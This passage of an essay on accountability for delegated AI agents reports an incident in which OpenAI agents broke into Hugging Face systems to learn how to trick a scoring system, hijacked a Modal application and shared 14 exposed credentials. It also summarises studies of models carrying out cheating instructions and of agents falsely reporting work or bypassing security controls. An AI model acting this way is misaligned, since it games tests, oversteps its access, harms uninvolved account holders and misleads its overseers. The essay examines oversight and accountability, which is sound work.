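OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI could remove information from the published version, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

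The reviewers found that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could trick it. Reporters had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the reviewers found that the agents could already produce those answers. According to OpenAI, the effort was pointless, since its own version of the scoring system didn't make the check the agents were trying to get past.

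But the reviewers judged the agents, not the company. Forlini says OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's page for the same report gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out late May, when employees first noticed the problem, and the week after the attack, when the company hadn't yet realised that its agents were responsible. The conduct of people at OpenAI matters most at those times. The reviewers also had no power to demand more or to impose a penalty. In Bovens's terms, they were a forum that could question and judge only within limits set by the actor, OpenAI.

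Hugging Face was a more independent judge. It disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and it published its technical report four weeks before OpenAI did. Forlini found Hugging Face's report more specific than OpenAI's, with code and evidence from the company's own systems. Few victims of an AI agent could do the same. If an agent altered a small business's records, the business might depend entirely on the agent's owner to find out what happened.

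OpenAI announced that it had quarantined the model that drove most of the attack, delayed some of its most advanced training runs, isolated its tests more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning. Of these measures, the quarantine is the closest to suspending an employee. It prevents harm in the same way, but it punishes nobody. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI has released, had also taken part in the attack by copying private test data into a public dataset.

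Delaying training hurts a company that competes with others to release better models. So OpenAI, unlike the MJ Rathbun agent, had something to lose, and it changed what it did. But the company chose these measures itself. They were sensible steps to prevent another breach, and they don't show outsiders whether anyone at OpenAI answered personally for continuing the tests. OpenAI's statement refers to "the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July without naming them, whereas headlines named the Ars Technica reporter within weeks of a much smaller mistake.

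### Telling the people affected

Having an identifiable organisation behind the agents made a large difference after 21 July. OpenAI had records, staff to examine them, money to change its systems and a reputation to protect. Shambaugh, by contrast, got only a few paragraphs from a stranger. OpenAI still couldn't give notice when it would have been most useful, because it didn't know that its agents, which it could have stopped, were causing harm. Hugging Face's staff had to deal with an intruder without knowing whose it was.

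On 9 July, an agent also took control of somebody's application on Modal, another cloud service, and used it as a base for later attacks. The next day, an agent collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. These people hadn't asked OpenAI to do anything, and probably didn't know its agents were using their accounts. An alert on 10 July would have let the credentials' owners replace them before the main attack.

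*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests that such people are easy to overlook. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, looking for descriptions of what an agent can do and how people can check, stop, repair or challenge its actions. Of these documents, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and policy texts.

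| Feature | Documents that clearly describe it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| The agent's use of software tools | 40 |
| Records of its activity | 37 |
| Points at which someone can stop it | 6 |
| Checks by something independent of the agent | 4 |
| Ways to repair the damage | 2 |
| Ways to challenge what it did | 1 |

The audit covers only what developers and researchers have made public, so some systems may have better safeguards than it shows. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that describe agents in detail rather than a random sample. Even with these limits, the difference between 37 and 1 is large. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete record of an agent's actions while the person it harmed gets no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to ask for a correction.

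Shambaugh learned of the attack on him immediately because the agent posted a link where he would see it. Without that link, he might have found out only when an employer asked about the post.

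## Delegating work to AI agents so that a person remains answerable

Shambaugh and Hugging Face both had to wait for somebody to admit owning the agents that had attacked them. Several researchers want to settle, before an agent starts work, who will answer for it. Most of their proposals rely on people to answer for the machine's part of the work, so their success depends on how well those people can do that.

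### Handing over a task and the authority to do it

The most detailed proposal is Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). It defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, which also includes a "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability" and an understanding about roles and limits. The definition covers people delegating to AI agents, agents delegating to each other, and agents delegating to people.

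Suppose a charity asks an AI agent to organise a conference for 80 people. Under the proposal, the agent would break the job into smaller tasks and keep dividing any task whose result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check. "Find a good hotel" might become "find a hotel within a mile of the station with 80 free rooms under £120 a night", which a program can verify. The agent would leave some tasks, such as choosing the speakers, to a person.

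The agent would then look for someone to do each task. Tomašev and colleagues imagine online markets in which agents and people bid for work and show digital certificates of their skills. Before work starts, the two sides agree on how often to report progress, what data the worker may see, and the penalty for failure. An agent can have standing permissions for routine tasks. For risky ones, its permissions last only as long as the task, and a person may have to approve them. An agent that passes on part of a task can pass on only the permissions that part requires. If an agent behaves suspiciously, the system cancels its permissions all the way down the chain.

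Whoever delegates a task can monitor only the result or follow each step. Following each step takes more resources, but Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential for long or critical tasks. Somebody also has to verify the finished work before the agent gets paid. The charity could check the booking itself or ask an outside auditor. Other options are a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the agreed program correctly, or a vote among several agents, with a reward for those in the majority. Neither would necessarily catch a bad choice of hotel, because the agreed program might be poor and agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

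### When agents hire other agents

The charity's agent might hire a booking agent, which hires a negotiating agent, which signs a non-refundable contract for the wrong week. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the charity's agent should hold the booking agent liable, because its agreement is with the booking agent. The booking agent can try to recover the loss from the negotiating agent, but it can't excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor. It also has to check the subcontractor's work and send a signed report to the charity's agent, which therefore monitors how well the booking agent monitors its subcontractor.

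The booking agent remains accountable after delegating the task, so "transfer" is a misleading word. Each delegation adds a party who must answer for the task and releases nobody further up the chain. This rule is sensible because otherwise anyone could escape blame by delegating.

It is harder to say what the charity itself should answer for. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a user can't reasonably audit an agent several steps away. They propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

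An agent's acceptance of liability means little if the agent owns nothing. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit money before they start and lose it if the work fails. But somebody has to supply that money, and if the deposit is small and nobody can find the agent's owner, the charity has the same problem as the cyclist who can sue only a robot.

They also expect agents to behave well because a bad reputation would reduce the agents' future earnings. DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry applies here, since losing earnings would worry the agent's owner and not the agent.

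Having the agent stop and ask a person is more promising, because the person can still prevent the mistake. But someone who has to approve every small step will soon approve without reading. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to interrupt people rarely over routine matters and to demand more thought when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, for instance by asking for a written justification. Their aim is to keep the person out of a "moral crumple zone", where they would take the blame for outcomes they had little control over.

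Machines can also delegate work to people. Ride-hailing software already assigns work to drivers and measures how well they do it, and Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to act as teammates and sometimes as managers. A driver with an impossible schedule needs a human manager who can explain it and change it, because he can't hold the software accountable.

### Credentials that lead back to a person

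None of this works if nobody knows whose agent it is. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a digital identity for agents with four parts:

- a fingerprint of the model the agent runs on
- a record of how it normally behaves
- a cryptographic key with which it can prove that it is the same agent
- an authorisation that ties its actions to a human for a limited time

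One threat they want to counter is an owner who denies responsibility for an agent. The expiry date could also limit the damage when an owner isn't paying attention. With a one-day credential, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to decide each day whether to keep the agent running, unless the operator had automated the renewal.

The behavioural record should reveal when someone secretly replaces an agent's model. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, which might have raised an alarm. But people often change models for ordinary reasons, such as price, so a website would need a way to recognise harmless changes.

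A cryptographic key does not necessarily identify an agent's owner. Ramil and colleagues propose letting people identify themselves with their existing logins or with an identifier that anyone can create. An identifier of the second kind can show that the same person authorised two agents without showing who that person is. To sue the owner, someone harmed by the agent needs a third party who has checked the owner's real name and is willing to disclose it.

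Some agents work inside a person's own account, where they book her flights or answer her messages. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) argue that the account holder should be able to authorise this, provided she can revoke the authority and the agent never does more than she could do herself. They would require platforms to accept agents that meet certain requirements, including explicit authorisation and auditable records, but let them refuse agents that don't. They support this with an economic model and invented figures, so it is an argument about incentives rather than evidence of how platforms behave.

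When an AI agent uses a person's account, the responsible person is easy to find. But a colleague who receives a promise from that account can't tell whether she or the agent made it. The records should show which of them did, because the colleague may want to ask her why she promised, and she may never have seen the message.

### Whether accountability makes people more careful

A credential identifies the person to question about an agent's work, but that person may not check the work. Long before there were AI agents, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information and thinking about it. This bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's advice without checking it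 or despite evidence that it is wrong.

*Automation*, a report for NASA, compared people who did the same tasks with and without an automated aid. When the aid worked, people who had it responded correctly 88.67 per cent of the time, compared with 83.68 per cent for those without it. But the aid also caused omission errors that people without it didn't make.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and the researchers told some of them that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for narrower parts of the task, such as speed, did not help in the same way. So an employer who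 judges reviewers by how many changes they approve may get faster approvals without more careful review.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots already answer for their passengers' safety, so a demand from an experimenter may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this by looking back through their data, and it may only show that careful pilots also feel accountable.

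Accountability may help most when the machine is often wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than the others, but only if they were not held accountable.

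These experiments support the idea that being answerable for a result can make people check a machine. They don't show that this works for someone who oversees a dozen agents for months, because participants in such studies have one task and some way to compare the aid's advice with other information.

### Instructions that leave the cheating to the machine

Accountability can also fail because the person who delegates would rather not know how the machine gets its results. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten die rolls. Participants earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

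| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a study of 801 other people who could choose whether to delegate, the results were similar among those who delegated. Köbis and colleagues think that people want to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a dial lets them profit from a lie without telling anyone to lie.

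Some participants may have turned the dial towards profit without realising that the machine would misreport the rolls. The results held when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, but that doesn't fully rule this out. For accountability, it hardly matters whether they realised, because someone who hasn't thought about what her instruction will lead to can't give a good account of it afterwards.

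In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for at least some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In this experiment and a similar one about taxes, people carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more if they complied, while language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent.

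The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which companies have since replaced, so today's rates may be different. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop most of them. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's own instructions, worked best.

A human subordinate can be an unplanned safeguard. A clerk whose boss tells her to falsify expenses may refuse, and she can later testify about who gave the order. An AI agent that complies removes the safeguard of refusal, but the system can still provide something like her testimony if it keeps a record of the agent's instructions. Investigators need that record as much as the log of the agent's actions, so it matters that OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach left out the exact instructions.

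Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Perhaps choosing an agent in advance keeps people from changing their minds when they are tempted to let others pay.

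### Forty changes a day

Even an honest and careful person can answer only for what she has time to examine. Suppose a programmer is responsible for AI agents that together make 40 changes to a company's software each day, and she needs 15 minutes to review each change properly. Reviewing them all would take ten hours. If she spent a full eight-hour day on reviews, with no breaks, meetings or work of her own, she could review 32 and would have to approve the other eight unread. If she could spare only four hours, she would have to approve 24 unread.

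She could get through all 40 by spending 12 minutes on each, but that isn't long enough to review any of them properly. Threatening to fire her might make her start earlier or skip lunch, but she still wouldn't have enough time.

If one of the unread changes deletes customers' orders, she can fairly be asked why she left that change unread rather than another, but not why she missed the error. She might have a good answer, for example that she had picked the eight that looked easiest to undo. If her manager insisted on 40 a day, the manager is answerable too.

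*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company with this problem. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably doesn't explain all of the increase, and the study's main estimate is that AI multiplied the number of changes by about 1.5.

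Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of changes roughly tripled. The number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. He and colleagues found that the division of reviewing between people and machines had changed greatly.

| Share of changes that received | Before the rise in AI use | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
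| A review with a written comment by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| A review by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments, so these figures don't prove that people stopped reading. But if they had read twice as much, they would probably have commented more.

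This doesn't seem to have hurt the company, at least not quickly. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though these measures would miss defects that take a long time to appear. Perhaps the AI-written code and the automated reviews were good enough. If so, the software's safety didn't depend on the human approvals, and it would be wrong to blame the people who gave them as if it had.

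This was one company, with no limits on its spending on AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For the heavy AI users it calls "fleet operators", the figure fell below 30 per cent. But only about 50 per cent of these people's changes were reviewed in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain the gap.

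An AI reviewer could help the programmer choose which 32 changes to read. But it is an automated aid of the kind Skitka and her colleagues studied. If the programmer checks only what it flags, she will miss any problems elsewhere.

### Failures that are hard to notice

Time to review doesn't help much if the reviewer can't see what went wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out their tasks. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 types. In about a tenth of the failures, the agent had reported doing something it hadn't done. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, but the user discovered that it had left one unchanged.

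They then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users. Users generally thought the more serious types were harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Users rated getting around a security control as the most serious. Flattery was far easier to spot, and 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it.

Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and they judged how noticeable it would be, so the study doesn't measure how often people miss one. The result is still plausible, because a user can see flattery in an agent's replies but doesn't see the agent bypass a security control. Someone who reads only the replies may therefore miss dangerous failures even if they catch the annoying ones.

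One participant no longer trusted the agent's summaries and always read the changes before accepting them. Mittal and colleagues suggest that software could make such checks easier by showing a trial run before the agent starts a task and evidence such as screenshots afterwards. The Hugging Face breach shows that this evidence should come from something the agent can't alter.

### What the answerable person needs

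If an agent can't answer for its work in the way a person can, it makes sense to give it a task only when some person can. The experiments and the figures on review suggest that this person needs at least:

- authority to decide what the agent may do, and to refuse more work than he or she can check
- information about what the agent did, from a source other than the agent
- time to use that information before the damage is done
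- the power to stop the agent and, where possible, undo what it did

The person answerable for the work also has to understand it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who hand over all the routine tasks may lose the skill to judge the difficult ones. They suggest sometimes giving people tasks that an agent could do, to keep them in practice.

These conditions make it fair to hold someone responsible, but they don't make that person careful. MJ Rathbun's operator had the time and authority to check the agent's posts but apparently didn't. The programmer with 40 changes may be very careful, but she lacks the time to check them all, and she also lacks the authority unless she can refuse some of them. A rule that only a human may sign, like the Linux kernel's, doesn't distinguish between the operator and the programmer.

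### Which tasks to hand over

Tomašev and colleagues would delegate more freely when a task is easy to check and undo. An agent can sort a charity's photographs if somebody keeps a copy, because a mistake would waste an afternoon at most. A person should approve a payment, a public accusation or the deletion of the only copy of a file before the agent goes ahead.

Being able to undo a mistake helps only if someone notices it in time. A nurse can correct a wrong dose in a patient's record in seconds, but the patient may already have taken the medicine. A task that looks reversible on a computer may therefore need approval in advance, because people may act on the result before anyone corrects it.

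Some decisions require a person to give their own reasons, however good the machine's work is. An employee who loses her job may want to know why her manager decided to dismiss her. If the manager can only forward an agent's assessment, the employee gets an explanation, but not from anyone who made the decision. An agent could collect the attendance records, but the manager would have to weigh them and be ready to defend the decision.

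For many tasks, accountability is no reason to refuse an agent. If the charity worker can check the list of hotels and answer for the booking, it doesn't matter that nobody can punish the agent that compiled the list. She may still have other reasons to refuse, such as privacy or concern for a colleague's job. It would also be inconsistent to reject an agent for lack of accountability but hire an anonymous contractor whom nobody could trace.

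Requiring a person to approve every result can even make things worse. When a machine is much more accurate than the person checking it, she may introduce errors by overruling it. If she accepts its advice and it is wrong, her employer may blame her for trusting a system she was right to trust. In such cases, it would be fairer for someone to answer for the decision to use the system, including how well they tested it and which results they let through unchecked. The programmer's manager could do this for the eight unread changes by writing and signing a rule on which kinds of change may skip review.
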